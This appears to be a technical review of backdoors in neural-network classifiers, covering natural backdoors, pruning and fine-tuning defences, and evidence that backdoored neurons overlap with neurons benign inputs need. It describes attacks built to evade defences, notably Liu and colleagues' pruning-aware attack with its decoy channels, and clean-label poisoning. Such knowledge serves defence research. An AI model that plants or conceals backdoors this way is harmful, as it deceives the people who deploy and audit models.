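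Some of these are as effective as planted backdoors. Tao and colleagues found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that made one ordinary VGG-16 assign 93.8% of ImageNet's validation images to a single class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, also found natural backdoors in image classifiers they had trained on benign data. Average attack success ranged from 54% to 88% across four networks, although some triggers covered as much as 12% of the image. They attribute natural backdoors to strong patterns in the training data that are associated with one label. Tao and colleagues also consider the dataset's composition the main cause, and add that the network's design and training procedure contribute.

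A neuron counts as backdoored if removing it weakens a natural backdoor, but that is no evidence that anyone tampered with the model. The assumption that one model in a hundred is backdoored makes sense only for planted backdoors, because all 56 of Tao and colleagues' models had a backdoor by their definition.

There is also less reason to expect the neurons behind a natural backdoor to be redundant. When the training data contain no triggered copies, the network must have learned to detect the pattern from benign examples. If the pattern helps identify a class, the neurons that detect it probably help classify benign images. A defender who looks only at redundant neurons could then miss them.

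### Pruning without an accusation

The low probability is a problem for someone who wants to blame a supplier, or to explain how a backdoor works by pointing to a neuron. It needn't be a problem for a defender who only wants to clean the model. In the hypothetical layer, removing all 350 redundant channels removes all 10 backdoored ones, and removing the other 340 does no harm if the network works as well without them.

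The decision to prune rests on different quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the model is backdoored and *q* the probability that pruning would then disable the backdoor. Let *H* be the harm that a working backdoor would do, and *c* the cost of the benign performance that pruning loses. Pruning is worthwhile if

$$p\,q\,H > c.$$

The probability that a given neuron is backdoored doesn't appear. But *q* is high only if the backdoor depends on redundant neurons. The defence also needs *c* to be small, and that can fail in several ways.

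A network that can do without any one of several neurons may not be able to do without all of them, as with N1 and N2 in the five-channel example. When Hu and colleagues removed the neurons with the most zeros from two layers of VGG-16, its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) fell from 88.4% to 85.9%. When they did the same in eight layers at once, it fell to 46.7%. Retraining raised it to 89.6%, but a defender with a few hundred clean images can hardly rely on a similar recovery.

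Li and colleagues' comparison of defences shows how much clean accuracy pruning can lose under those conditions. They applied fine-pruning to backdoored ResNet-18 networks using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over ten attacks, clean accuracy dropped from about 93% to 84%, and the attacks still succeeded 60% of the time. On a subset of ImageNet, with six attacks, accuracy fell from 90% to 81% and attack success was still 89%. These figures come from a paper that proposes a rival method, and they are far worse than those of Pang and colleagues, who found that fine-pruning hardly changed clean accuracy. Still, the contrast suggests that a defence that preserves clean accuracy in one setup may not do so in another.

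Pruning can also reduce the accuracy of a model that has no backdoor. If one model in a hundred is backdoored and the defender prunes them all, 99 of the prunings only do damage. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such false alarms for their own defence, which resets suspect neurons during training and then continues to train. On nine benign networks, it lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average. The loss was small on CIFAR-10 and a set of road signs, but between 4 and 5.5 points on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their method doesn't select neurons for redundancy, so these figures don't apply directly to pruning, but any accuracy lost on benign models should be counted against pruning too.

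Even a small average loss may be unacceptable if it falls on a few classes, as it did in Hooker and colleagues' experiments. They also found that heavily pruned networks were more sensitive to blur, noise and other image corruptions, which an evaluation on clean test images would not reveal. Removing redundant neurons that are not backdoored therefore does little harm when the network has plenty of spare capacity, the defender checks the loss from removing the whole group, and the clean data cover the inputs that matter in use.

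Fine-pruning can preserve most of a model's clean accuracy and still fail to remove the backdoor. In Li and colleagues' comparison, its results varied widely between attacks that began with success rates of almost 100%. It reduced the success rate of SIG, an attack that overlays a faint wave pattern on the image, to 24% and lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. Clean accuracy fell by about the same amount with another attack, labelled FC, but that attack still succeeded 98% of the time.

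## When does a backdoor use neurons that benign inputs need?

A backdoor may survive the pruning of dormant neurons because its neurons are redundant on benign inputs but not dormant. A better measure than mean activation could then find them. But if benign inputs need those neurons, as real target images need H in network 2, no measure of redundancy will find them. An attacker can force the backdoor to use neurons that benign inputs need, as Liu and colleagues showed, but this can also happen when the attacker only poisons the training data and training determines which neurons the backdoor uses.

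To tell these cases apart, researchers have to remove neurons and measure the effect on both tasks, but most of the evidence for overlap is less direct.

### Hybrid filters in ResNet-18

The most direct evidence comes from *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. Li and colleagues plotted the clean loss change of individual filters against their backdoor loss change, in shallow and deep convolutional layers of ResNet-18 networks under six attacks. One of the attacks leaves the training labels correct, and two use triggers that differ from image to image. Some filters had positive values on both measures, so removing one of them harms both the clean and backdoor tasks.

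The plots show that hybrid filters exist, but not how common they are, and Li and colleagues give no counts by layer or by attack. They define the filter types with thresholds but draw the dividing lines in the plots at zero. A filter can therefore appear as a hybrid even if removing it barely raises the clean loss, as with N1 in the five-channel example. Removing one filter at a time can also miss hybrid filters if other filters compensate for their removal.

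Li and colleagues give the first convolutional layer as an example of where hybrid filters occur. There is good reason to expect them there, because clean and triggered images all pass through that layer, which has only 64 filters in ResNet-18, compared with 512 in the last convolutional layer. Early filters are also mostly simple edge and colour detectors, which can respond to a trigger as well as to ordinary images.

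But hybrid filters did not make these backdoors hard to remove. Li and colleagues' defence tries to remove filters that serve only the backdoor and spare the hybrid filters that clean accuracy depends on. It nearly eliminated most of the backdoors and reduced clean accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. The trigger's signal has to pass through the whole network to change the answer, so a defender can block it at a layer where the backdoored neurons are redundant, even if those in the first layer are hybrid. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* supports this explanation, reporting that backdoored neurons connect strongly to backdoored neurons in the previous layer, while clean neurons barely connect to them.

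The same paper describes backdoored neurons that were redundant but not dormant. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored ResNet-18, fine-pruning removed 88 dormant neurons, none of which had a positive backdoor loss change. The neurons with the largest backdoor loss changes had negative clean loss changes, so removing any one of them would lower the loss on clean images. These neurons must have been active on some clean images, because removing a silent neuron would not change the loss. Pruning failed here because it selected neurons for low activity and so missed the most important backdoored neurons.

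The location of backdoored neurons also seems to depend on the trigger. According to Li and colleagues, triggers that cover the whole image lead to more backdoored neurons in shallow layers. They therefore pruned all four blocks of the network for Blend, which mixes a pattern into the whole image, and WaNet, which warps it, but only the last two blocks for most other attacks. If the shallow backdoored neurons were mostly hybrid, pruning them should lower clean accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10, it fell by only 0.3 points for Blend and 0.8 for WaNet, and attack success ended below 2% for both. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, it fell by 3.7 points for WaNet, the largest drop among the six attacks they tested.

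### A trigger in network traffic

An attacker can hide a trigger among the thousands of pixels in an image. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers that separate attacks from normal network traffic, where the trigger is a change in a few numbers. Each input is a flow, the series of packets in one connection, represented as a short list of features such as duration and packet count.

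The trigger uses a packet's time-to-live, a counter that limits how long the packet can circulate in the network. This counter normally stays constant within a flow. The attacker changes it by one in the first packet, so its standard deviation over the flow is small but not zero. The attacker then trains the classifier to treat attack flows with this property as normal.

Bachl and colleagues planted the backdoor in a multilayer perceptron and a random forest of 100 decision trees. The perceptron had five layers of 512 neurons, and each neuron received all the outputs of the previous layer. Each tree in the forest tests a flow's features one after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's answer. The researchers pruned the leaves that clean flows used least.

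| | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-IDS-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Flows in the dataset | over 2 million | over 2.3 million |
| Flows in which time-to-live varies without the attack | 7 | 965 |
| Backdoor in the perceptron after pruning | intact | intact |
| Backdoor success in the forest after pruning | near 0% | about 30% |

The perceptron's backdoor survived every version of pruning. Bachl and colleagues tried removing the neurons with the lowest mean activation from all layers, from only the first layer, and from only the last. They also tried ranking neurons by how often they fired instead of how strongly. In another version, they reversed the backdoor so that it made normal traffic look like an attack, in case the small number of attack flows in the data was the problem. Pruning too many neurons lowered accuracy on clean flows without removing the backdoor.

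On CIC-IDS-2017, Bachl and colleagues computed the correlation between each neuron's activation and the presence of the trigger. If the backdoor were in dormant neurons, those pruned first should have high correlations and those pruned later should have low ones. The correlations did not follow this pattern, and many were intermediate. Bachl and colleagues conclude that the network uses most neurons for both the backdoor and regular traffic.

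The missing pattern is good evidence that the backdoor wasn't concentrated in the least active neurons. The intermediate correlations are weaker evidence of overlap. Suppose half of the flows carry the trigger, and a neuron fires, always at the same strength, on half of the triggered flows and on no others. The neuron is dormant on clean traffic, yet its correlation with the trigger is only 0.58. A correlation also doesn't show whether the model needs a neuron for clean traffic, because that depends on what happens when the neuron is removed.

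The forest is easier to interpret because each tree sends a flow to exactly one leaf, so a leaf that no clean flow reaches has no effect on clean traffic. On UNSW-NB15, pruning the least used leaves almost eliminated the backdoor, and accuracy was still well above 99% with 90% of the leaves gone. Bachl and colleagues attribute the weaker result on CIC-IDS-2017 to ordinary flows in which time-to-live also varies. They used about a sixth of the data to decide which leaves clean flows use. A random sample of that size would contain about 160 flows with varying time-to-live from CIC-IDS-2017 but one from UNSW-NB15. Some of those 160 could reach the same leaves as triggered flows and keep those leaves from being pruned. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets differ in many other ways. Deleting all 965 such flows from CIC-IDS-2017 and repeating the experiment would test it.

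The frequency of the trigger's feature cannot explain why pruning failed on the perceptron, because it failed on both datasets. A possible explanation, which Bachl and colleagues do not test, is that the perceptron has spare capacity in its weights. A first-layer neuron computes

$$a = w \cdot x + v s + b,$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of time-to-live, *v* is its weight, *x* and *w* are the other features and their weights, and *b* is the bias. On clean traffic *s* is almost always constant, so the bias can cancel any effect of *v*. Training can then set *v* to suit the trigger in a neuron that clean traffic needs, at almost no cost to clean accuracy. The neuron is in use, but one of its weights is free.

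A convolutional filter offers less of this freedom. It applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a weight that responds to the trigger also responds to ordinary content. This might be why pruning worked on Liu and colleagues' convolutional networks but failed on the networks Bachl and colleagues tested, a difference the latter found surprising. This explanation also fits Bachl and colleagues' observation that the first layer mattered most. Of the many pruning strategies they combined with fine-tuning, only pruning part of the first layer discernibly reduced the backdoor's success after one pass through the clean data, mainly on CIC-IDS-2017.

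### Clean-label poisoning in spiking networks

Many poisoning attacks change the labels of the examples that carry the trigger. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to training examples that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct and checking them doesn't reveal the attack.

*Temporal Poisoning*, published in July 2026, tests such an attack on spiking networks that classify recordings from event cameras. These cameras record an event, with its time, whenever the brightness at a pixel changes. The trigger changes only the times of the events. One version moves all the events in a recording into one of 16 time steps without changing the number of events at each pixel.

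Timing matters because a spiking neuron adds up its inputs while the total leaks away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the leak halves the total at each step, inputs of 0.4 in three successive steps give totals of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the neuron does not fire. It does fire if the same input, 1.2 in all, arrives in one step.

The paper ran its pruning test on the last spiking layer before the output, allowing clean accuracy to fall by at most 4 points. The table shows how far attack success fell, with standard errors over three training runs.

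| Dataset | Network | Parameters (millions) | Neurons in the pruned layer | Fall in attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | convolutional | 17.1 | 2,048 | 0 ± 0 |
| N-MNIST | transformer | 0.48 | 128 | 0 ± 0 |
| DVS-Gesture | convolutional | 1.70 | 512 | 25 ± 14 |
| DVS-Gesture | transformer | 0.48 | 128 | 0 ± 0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | convolutional | 4.69 | 512 | 12 ± 11 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | transformer | 0.48 | 128 | 28 ± 27 |

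Attack success did not change in three of the six cases, and the two largest drops varied so much between runs that they may not be real effects. The paper's explanation is that clean-label poisoning doesn't edit the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean samples already use. This explanation is an inference from the failure of pruning. The paper doesn't measure how removing individual neurons affects each task or compare the attack with one that changes the labels.

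The argument also has a gap, because poisoning with changed labels doesn't change the weights directly either, and pruning worked on networks that Liu and colleagues had poisoned that way. They had to prune most of a layer before the backdoor failed, but *Temporal Poisoning* doesn't report the share of neurons removed. If pruning reached the allowed loss of accuracy early, it may have stopped before it removed the backdoored neurons.

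Two other features of the experiment might produce overlap regardless of the labels. Training began with clean data and introduced the poisoned samples only in a later phase, when many neurons already had a use. The trigger consists of the recording's own events at new times, so it probably excites many of the same neurons as the original recording.

Earlier experiments with changed labels are another reason to doubt that clean labels are responsible. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) removed 80% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of spiking networks, starting with the least influential. On N-MNIST, with a trigger in every frame, clean accuracy fell from 99% to 89% and the attack still succeeded 99% of the time. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) also reports that pruning alone lowered clean accuracy and left attack success high. But one passage in that paper describes the defence as removing the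 neurons with the highest activation, which would not test dormant neurons.

The other results in *Flashy Backdoor* are harder to interpret. On DVS-Gesture, pruning reduced the success rate of attacks with small triggers to below 10%, but clean accuracy was then only 23% to 42%. On CIFAR10-DVS, two attacks with large triggers still succeeded almost 100% of the time when clean accuracy was about 11% or 12%. CIFAR10-DVS has ten classes, so a network that assigned every recording to the target class would give nearly the same figures without detecting any trigger.

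*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the labels. It argues that nearly every neuron in a spiking network is indispensable because the network encodes information in precise spike times. Pruning would then damage clean accuracy before it weakened the backdoor much. This claim seems too strong for N-MNIST, where pruning 80% of a layer in the *Flashy Backdoor* networks reduced accuracy by only 5 to 20 points, depending on the attack.

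Clean labels might still matter, because they change how the network learns the trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) points out that the trigger has to compete with the real features of the target class. In the five-channel example, a target image already scores 3 without a trigger, and the slope of the logistic loss at that score is about 0.05 in size. A non-target image that the attacker has relabelled as the target scores −7, where the slope is about 1, so it pushes training towards the trigger about 21 times as strongly. The weaker push from clean-label images might only slightly adjust neurons that target images already activate. But a clean-label trigger may have to be unusually distinctive for the network to learn it at all, which would make separate neurons more likely.

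Li and colleagues' comparison of defences doesn't settle this question. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning reduced the success rates of two clean-label attacks to 36% and 24%. Five attacks that change labels still succeeded between 25% and 76% of the time, so the clean-label attacks were among the easier ones to weaken. But FC, the attack that still succeeded 98% of the time, also comes from a paper on clean-label poisoning. These attacks use different triggers, so the differences in success rate may have nothing to do with the labels. A controlled test would use the same trigger with and without changed labels and measure both loss changes for every neuron.

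### Ghost neurons

Overlap may also occur near the output. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) describe "ghost neurons" in the penultimate layer of image classifiers. This small group fires both for the trigger and for patterns belonging to real classes.

Sikka and colleagues looked for ghost neurons using attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to a class's score. On clean images, they computed attributions for a class other than the one the network had chosen. When that class was the attacker's target in a backdoored network, the neurons with high attributions on triggered images also had high attributions on the clean images. They illustrate this with one network and with heat maps for one of its ghost neurons. Both the trigger and other parts of the image activated that neuron.

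They then set the highest-ranked neurons, a few at a time, to twice the maximum activation in the layer. Clean accuracy fell sharply in a backdoored network and more gradually in a benign one. A detector trained on these accuracy curves to tell the two apart scored 0.95 on 810 classifiers of handwritten digits, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It scored 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72 on three increasingly difficult collections of about a thousand traffic-sign classifiers each.

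Excitation finds neurons that can force the target class. These may be dormant, redundant or hybrid, so the experiment doesn't show that benign inputs need them, or even use them. In network 1, for example, raising T by 12 moves every clean non-target image into the target class, although T is dormant on all of them.

The attributions are somewhat better evidence. One of the two methods that Sikka and colleagues used multiplies activations by gradients, so a neuron must be active on clean images to get any attribution from them. But the network may not need a neuron that has high attribution, as N1 and N2 show in the five-channel example. Sikka and colleagues did not remove the ghost neurons, so it is still unknown whether those neurons are hybrid.

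We would expect ghost neurons if the trigger makes the network detect features of the target class and the last layers then work as usual. Although ghost neurons seem to conflict with the late neurons Gu and colleagues found, which responded only to the trigger, both kinds could exist in the same network. The neurons that detect the trigger could pass their signal to neurons that represent the target class.

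### Conditions that favour overlap

Several conditions could make overlap more likely. A direct test would vary one condition, hold the rest of the attack fixed and measure both loss changes.

| Condition | Tested directly? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | In part | Li and colleagues measured both loss changes in shallow and deep layers, but did not count hybrid filters |
| Trigger's feature occurs in benign data | No | Bachl and colleagues compared two datasets, and the difference appeared in a forest's leaves, not in neurons |
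| Clean-label poisoning | No | *Temporal Poisoning* has no comparison with changed labels |
| Large triggers | No | *Flashy Backdoor* varied trigger size but measured only the results of pruning |
| Few poisoned examples | No | Li and colleagues varied the number but measured only the results of pruning |
| Small networks | No | The spiking networks differ in size, but also in design and data |

*Flashy Backdoor* suggests that small triggers rely on less influential neurons, which makes them easier to remove by pruning. On DVS-Gesture, attacks with triggers covering the whole frame succeeded between 56% and nearly 100% of the time after pruning, compared with less than 10% for small triggers. On N-MNIST, however, attacks with small triggers succeeded more often after pruning (81% to 99%) than those with whole-frame triggers (69% to 78%).

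The evidence on the number of poisoned examples is more suggestive. Li and colleagues write that at very low poisoning rates, backdoored neurons blend in with clean ones. When they poisoned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the BadNets trigger, their defence reduced attack success from 100% to 0.5% and clean accuracy by 0.3 points. With 250 poisoned images, attack success fell from 99% to 10% and clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Overlap would produce this larger loss of clean accuracy, but so would a defence that had more trouble finding the backdoored neurons and removed clean ones by mistake. With 250 poisoned images in a version of the attack that shifts every class to the next one, clean accuracy fell by only 1 point, but attack success also fell only from 64% to 44%.

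A small network should have less spare capacity, which would force the backdoor and the benign task to share neurons. The spiking networks show no such trend. Pruning had no effect on the backdoor in the largest of them, which has 17.1 million parameters. The largest average fall and two of the three zeros came from the smallest design. Bachl and colleagues' perceptron also had ample capacity, with 2,560 neurons for a short list of features, and pruning failed there too. Training one design at several widths on the same poisoned data, and counting the hybrid neurons at each width, would separate the effect of size from other factors.

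## Can an attacker force benign and backdoor behaviour into the same neurons?

Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker is a company that trains a network for a customer. The company controls the training procedure as well as the data, and can even set weights by hand. But it has to return a network of the customer's design, and the network has to do well on validation data that the company has never seen.

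Liu and colleagues found that pruning defeated three ordinary attacks. They then designed a "pruning-aware" attack that made clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons in all three of their test cases.

### What happened when a defender pruned

In the face network, about 84% of the channels in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both clean and triggered images, and both kinds of image activated the rest. The shared channels made up about 15% of the layer in the speech network and about 3% in the traffic-sign network.

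Activity shared between clean and triggered inputs is weak evidence by itself that benign and backdoor behaviour use the same neurons. A face with the trigger sunglasses is still a face, so it should activate most of the channels that an ordinary face does, whichever channels the backdoor uses. But in this attack, unlike the ordinary one, no group of channels responded only to the trigger.

A defender who prunes the least active channels first removes the dormant ones without affecting either task, then starts removing the shared ones. In the face network, clean accuracy had already dropped below 23% by the time attack success fell. In the speech network, both fell gradually, and reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. In the traffic-sign network, pruning lowered clean accuracy but attack success stayed high.

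The face network may have lost its ordinary ability first because telling 1,283 people apart is harder than recognising one pair of sunglasses. The backdoor can therefore probably work with fewer of the shared channels.

These three networks prove that backdoored neurons need not be dormant or redundant. They don't show how many of the shared channels are hybrid, because Liu and colleagues did not measure the two loss changes for single channels. Some shared channels in the face network may matter only for recognising faces. But its backdoor survived the removal of every dormant channel and enough others to ruin clean accuracy, so it must have relied on some of the channels most active on clean faces.

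The dormant channels are evidence against the converse claim, that redundant neurons are backdoored. Most of the layer in the face network is redundant, and none of those channels contributes to the backdoor. Liu and colleagues call them decoys, because a defender who prunes by activation removes them first without weakening the backdoor. Inspecting them doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because they have the same weights as in an honestly trained network, where they would also be dormant. In the hypothetical layer of 512 channels, this attack would reduce the number of backdoored channels that are redundant from 10 to 0, so the probability that a redundant channel is backdoored would be zero even though the model is backdoored.

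Forcing the overlap barely changed attack success or clean accuracy in two of the three cases. Before any defence, the pruning-aware attack on the face network succeeded 99.8% of the time, against 100% for the ordinary attack, and clean accuracy was 97.4% instead of 97.8%. The speech figures were just as close. For traffic signs, attack success was 90% instead of 99%, and clean accuracy was 82.0% instead of 84.9%, although Liu and colleagues describe clean accuracy as the same for both attacks in all three cases. The traffic-sign network also had the smallest share of active channels, so it may have been short of capacity.

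Attackers who can edit the weights may be able to hide a backdoor from other defences as well as pruning. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves, under two assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can distinguish its backdoored classifiers from copies of the clean originals with noise added. The assumptions are that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is computationally hard and that the noise is too small to change the classifiers' answers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* conjectures that a defender with no clean model for comparison cannot detect a related kind of backdoor.

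### How a shared neuron can carry a trigger

Liu and colleagues suggested that a backdoor can suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or depend on how strongly a shared neuron fires. They did not test which of these their own attack used. The five-channel example above illustrates both.

The distinction matters to a defender. In network 2, capping H at 6, its value on real target images, stops the attack without the harm caused by removing H. Target images still score 3, and a triggered non-target image scores 6 − 8 + 1 = −1, so the network classifies it correctly. Any cap between 3 and 7 would work. But capping activations cannot help if the trigger works by silencing N1 and N2.

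In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) propose a defence of this kind, which learns an upper limit on each neuron's activation from a small set of clean images. They based it on measurements in ResNet-18 networks with eleven different backdoors. In one layer of each network, they selected the 1% of neurons that contributed most to the network's answers on triggered images. Across 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, these neurons fired much more strongly on the triggered ones. In a network without a backdoor, the same trigger patch made no visible difference.

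This is consistent with the idea that neurons encode the trigger by how strongly they fire, but it doesn't show that the neurons were shared. Channel T in network 1 also fires much more strongly on triggered images, because it doesn't fire on any others. To show that a shared neuron encodes the trigger this way, Cheng and colleagues would also have had to remove the selected neurons and measure the loss on clean images.

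### Fine-tuning the shared neurons

Liu and colleagues counter their own attack by adding fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data at a low learning rate, which took a few minutes in their experiments. They argue that it should work best where pruning fails, because a ReLU neuron gets a gradient only from inputs that activate it.

Take a neuron with inputs *x*, incoming weights *w* and bias *b*, whose output *a* = max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*) reaches a neuron in the next layer through an outgoing weight *u*. If *z* is the next neuron's weighted input and *L* the loss, the gradients are

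$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot x + b > 0]\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,a.$$

The indicator **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so both gradients are zero whenever the neuron is inactive. Apart from any weight decay, fine-tuning therefore does not change a neuron's incoming or outgoing weights if no clean input activates it. It can change a neuron that clean inputs activate, which may disrupt that neuron's response to the trigger.

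If this explanation is right, fine-tuning should do little against an ordinary attack that uses dormant neurons and much more against the pruning-aware attack. Fine-pruning, which prunes first and then fine-tunes, should work against both. The table gives the attack success rates that Liu and colleagues reported.

| Task | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
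| Face recognition | pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech recognition | pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Neither defence lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and both raised it for traffic signs. Fine-pruning worked well as a practical defence, reducing attack success to 2% or less in both targeted attacks. Some failures remained on traffic signs, where any misclassification counted as one.

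Only the traffic-sign network behaved as the gradient argument predicts. Fine-tuning it cut attack success by 7 points for the ordinary attack and 48 points for the pruning-aware one. In the speech network, fine-tuning worked slightly less well against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one. In the face network, fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary backdoor, even though pruning had shown that this backdoor depended on neurons with little activity on clean faces.

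One possible explanation for the face result is that fine-tuning can disable a backdoor without changing the neurons that detect the trigger. The backdoor works only if the trigger's signal outweighs the evidence for the right answer, and fine-tuning can strengthen that evidence. Suppose further training doubles the contributions of H, N1 and N2 in network 1, which lowers the loss on clean images. Clean scores move from −7 and 3 to −15 and 5. T is frozen and still contributes 12 on a triggered non-target image, but the image now scores 12 − 16 + 1 = −3, so the backdoor no longer works.

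In the speech network with the pruning-aware backdoor, attack success was 52% after fine-tuning alone and 0% after fine-pruning. These figures contradict Liu and colleagues' remark that the two defences work equally well against the pruning-aware attack. The difference is also unexpected if, according to their account, pruning removes only decoys from such a network. Decoys are silent on clean data, so removing them shouldn't affect the fine-tuning that follows. Perhaps the pruning step, which continues until clean accuracy drops, also removed some of the shared channels.

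### The attacker's choice

An attacker who knows about these defences has to decide whether forcing an overlap is worthwhile. Liu and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success, and the attacker tries to minimise it. They give the payoff matrix for speech recognition. The traffic-sign columns below apply the same formula to their results.

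| Defence | Speech, ordinary | Speech, pruning-aware | Traffic signs, ordinary | Traffic signs, pruning-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 | −0.064 | 0.453 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 | 0.585 | 0.508 |

Fine-pruning gives the defender a higher score against every attack in the table, so the defender should choose it even without knowing which attack to expect. In the face network the choice hardly matters, because every combination of attack and defence scores 0.977 or 0.978.

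The attacker's best choice is less consistent. Liu and colleagues write that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. That is right for traffic signs, but in their speech matrix the pruning-aware attack leaves the defender worse off, at 0.468 compared with 0.555 under the ordinary attack. If the attacker expects fine-pruning, the ordinary attack is slightly better for speech and the pruning-aware attack is better for traffic signs. Forcing the overlap clearly helps the attacker only against a defender who prunes without fine-tuning, and that defence is not in the matrix.

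### Does fine-tuning fail because the neurons are dormant?

*BAN* (2024) still uses the gradient argument, arguing that standard fine-tuning fails because clean data do not activate the backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested the idea at the level of neurons in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They fine-tuned a network with a Blend backdoor on 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Attack success fell only from 98% to 82%.

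They then ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by trigger-activated change and compared their gradients on the first batch of 256 clean images. The gradients were small for all the neurons, with no marked difference between the two ends of the ranking. If dormancy protected the backdoor, neurons that responded strongly to the trigger should have had smaller gradients than the rest. Zhu and colleagues explain the small gradients by arguing that the network already fits clean data well, so further training changes it little. The comparison covered only one attack, one layer and one batch, but it tests the argument more directly than attack success after fine-tuning does.

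*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by tracking the loss along the path from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. Clean loss fell steadily, but the weights stayed in a "backdoor region" where the loss on the attacker's task was still low. The paper used all the available clean samples to rule out a shortage of data as the cause. Liu and colleagues had already warned that an attacker might supply weights close to a solution that works well on clean data but still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would be equivalent to training from scratch.

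If fine-tuning fails because it barely changes the weights, sharing neurons with benign inputs doesn't make a backdoor more vulnerable and may even help it survive. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) varied the share of poisoned training images in CIFAR-10. When 10% or more were poisoned, fine-tuning removed three common backdoors. At 1%, the BadNets attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time after fine-tuning, and the Blend attack 82%.

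In plots of the networks' internal representations for Blend, triggered images formed their own cluster with 10% poisoning but were mixed in with clean images of the target class with 1%. Min and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning fails when clean and backdoor features are entangled, which is nearly the opposite of what Liu and colleagues predicted. Min and colleagues tested this by resetting the final layer to random weights and retraining the layers before it, to force the representations to change. Averaged over four attacks at two low poisoning rates, attack success was 15% after this treatment and 74% after ordinary fine-tuning. The treatment also lowered clean accuracy by almost 3 points.

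Entangled representations don't necessarily mean shared neurons, because two groups of images can lie close together in a plot if they produce similar activity overall, even when a few neurons respond only to the trigger. Min and colleagues did not check for such neurons by removing them individually.

Min and colleagues' results at high poisoning rates also support the explanation above for the face network. Retraining only the final layer brought attack success below 5%, so the backdoor could be removed without changing any earlier neuron's weights. Liu and colleagues had put the trigger on images of about 14% of the people in the face data, which is in the range where Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning works. But fine-tuning barely weakened the traffic-sign backdoor, even though half of the training images carried the trigger.

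The results also depend on how the defender fine-tunes. Min and colleagues removed the Blend backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate, but it survived at the same rate in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The two groups used slightly different versions of ResNet-18 and may have used different learning rates.

Pruning before fine-tuning still helps on average. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues report that average attack success fell from 96% to 39% after fine-tuning and to 22% after fine-pruning. Some attacks, though, succeeded much more often when pruning came first. A clean-label attack succeeded 11% of the time after fine-tuning and 79% after fine-pruning, and an attack labelled Trojan succeeded 36% of the time after fine-tuning and 68% after fine-pruning. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports that fine-tuning can unintentionally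 restore a backdoor that an earlier step had weakened, which may partly explain this.

Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning does to a backdoor in shared neurons. Cheng and colleagues argue that such neurons survive both pruning and fine-tuning, because changing them enough to remove the backdoor would also reduce clean accuracy, but they illustrate this with a diagram rather than measurements of individual neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* also predicts, but does not test, that fine-tuning would restore clean accuracy and leave its backdoor in place. Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware networks are the clearest cases of deliberate overlap. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from one of these networks, roughly halved its success in another, and reduced its success by a third in the last.

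## Which other measurements separate backdoored neurons from merely redundant ones?

In network 1 of the five-channel example, measuring a channel's activation on clean images, or the effect of removing it on those images, cannot distinguish T, which carries the backdoor, from D, which does nothing. Later defences also use how a neuron behaves when its weights change, the size of those weights, the statistics left from training, and the probable effect of a trigger.

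| Method | What it measures | Data it needs | Does it assume that backdoored neurons are redundant on benign inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | how far the clean loss can rise when weights and biases change slightly | small clean set | the explanation does, the calculation only in part |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | how strongly a channel could respond to a change in the image | none | no |
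| Magnitude-based neuron pruning | mismatch between weight norm and clean loss change | small clean set | yes |
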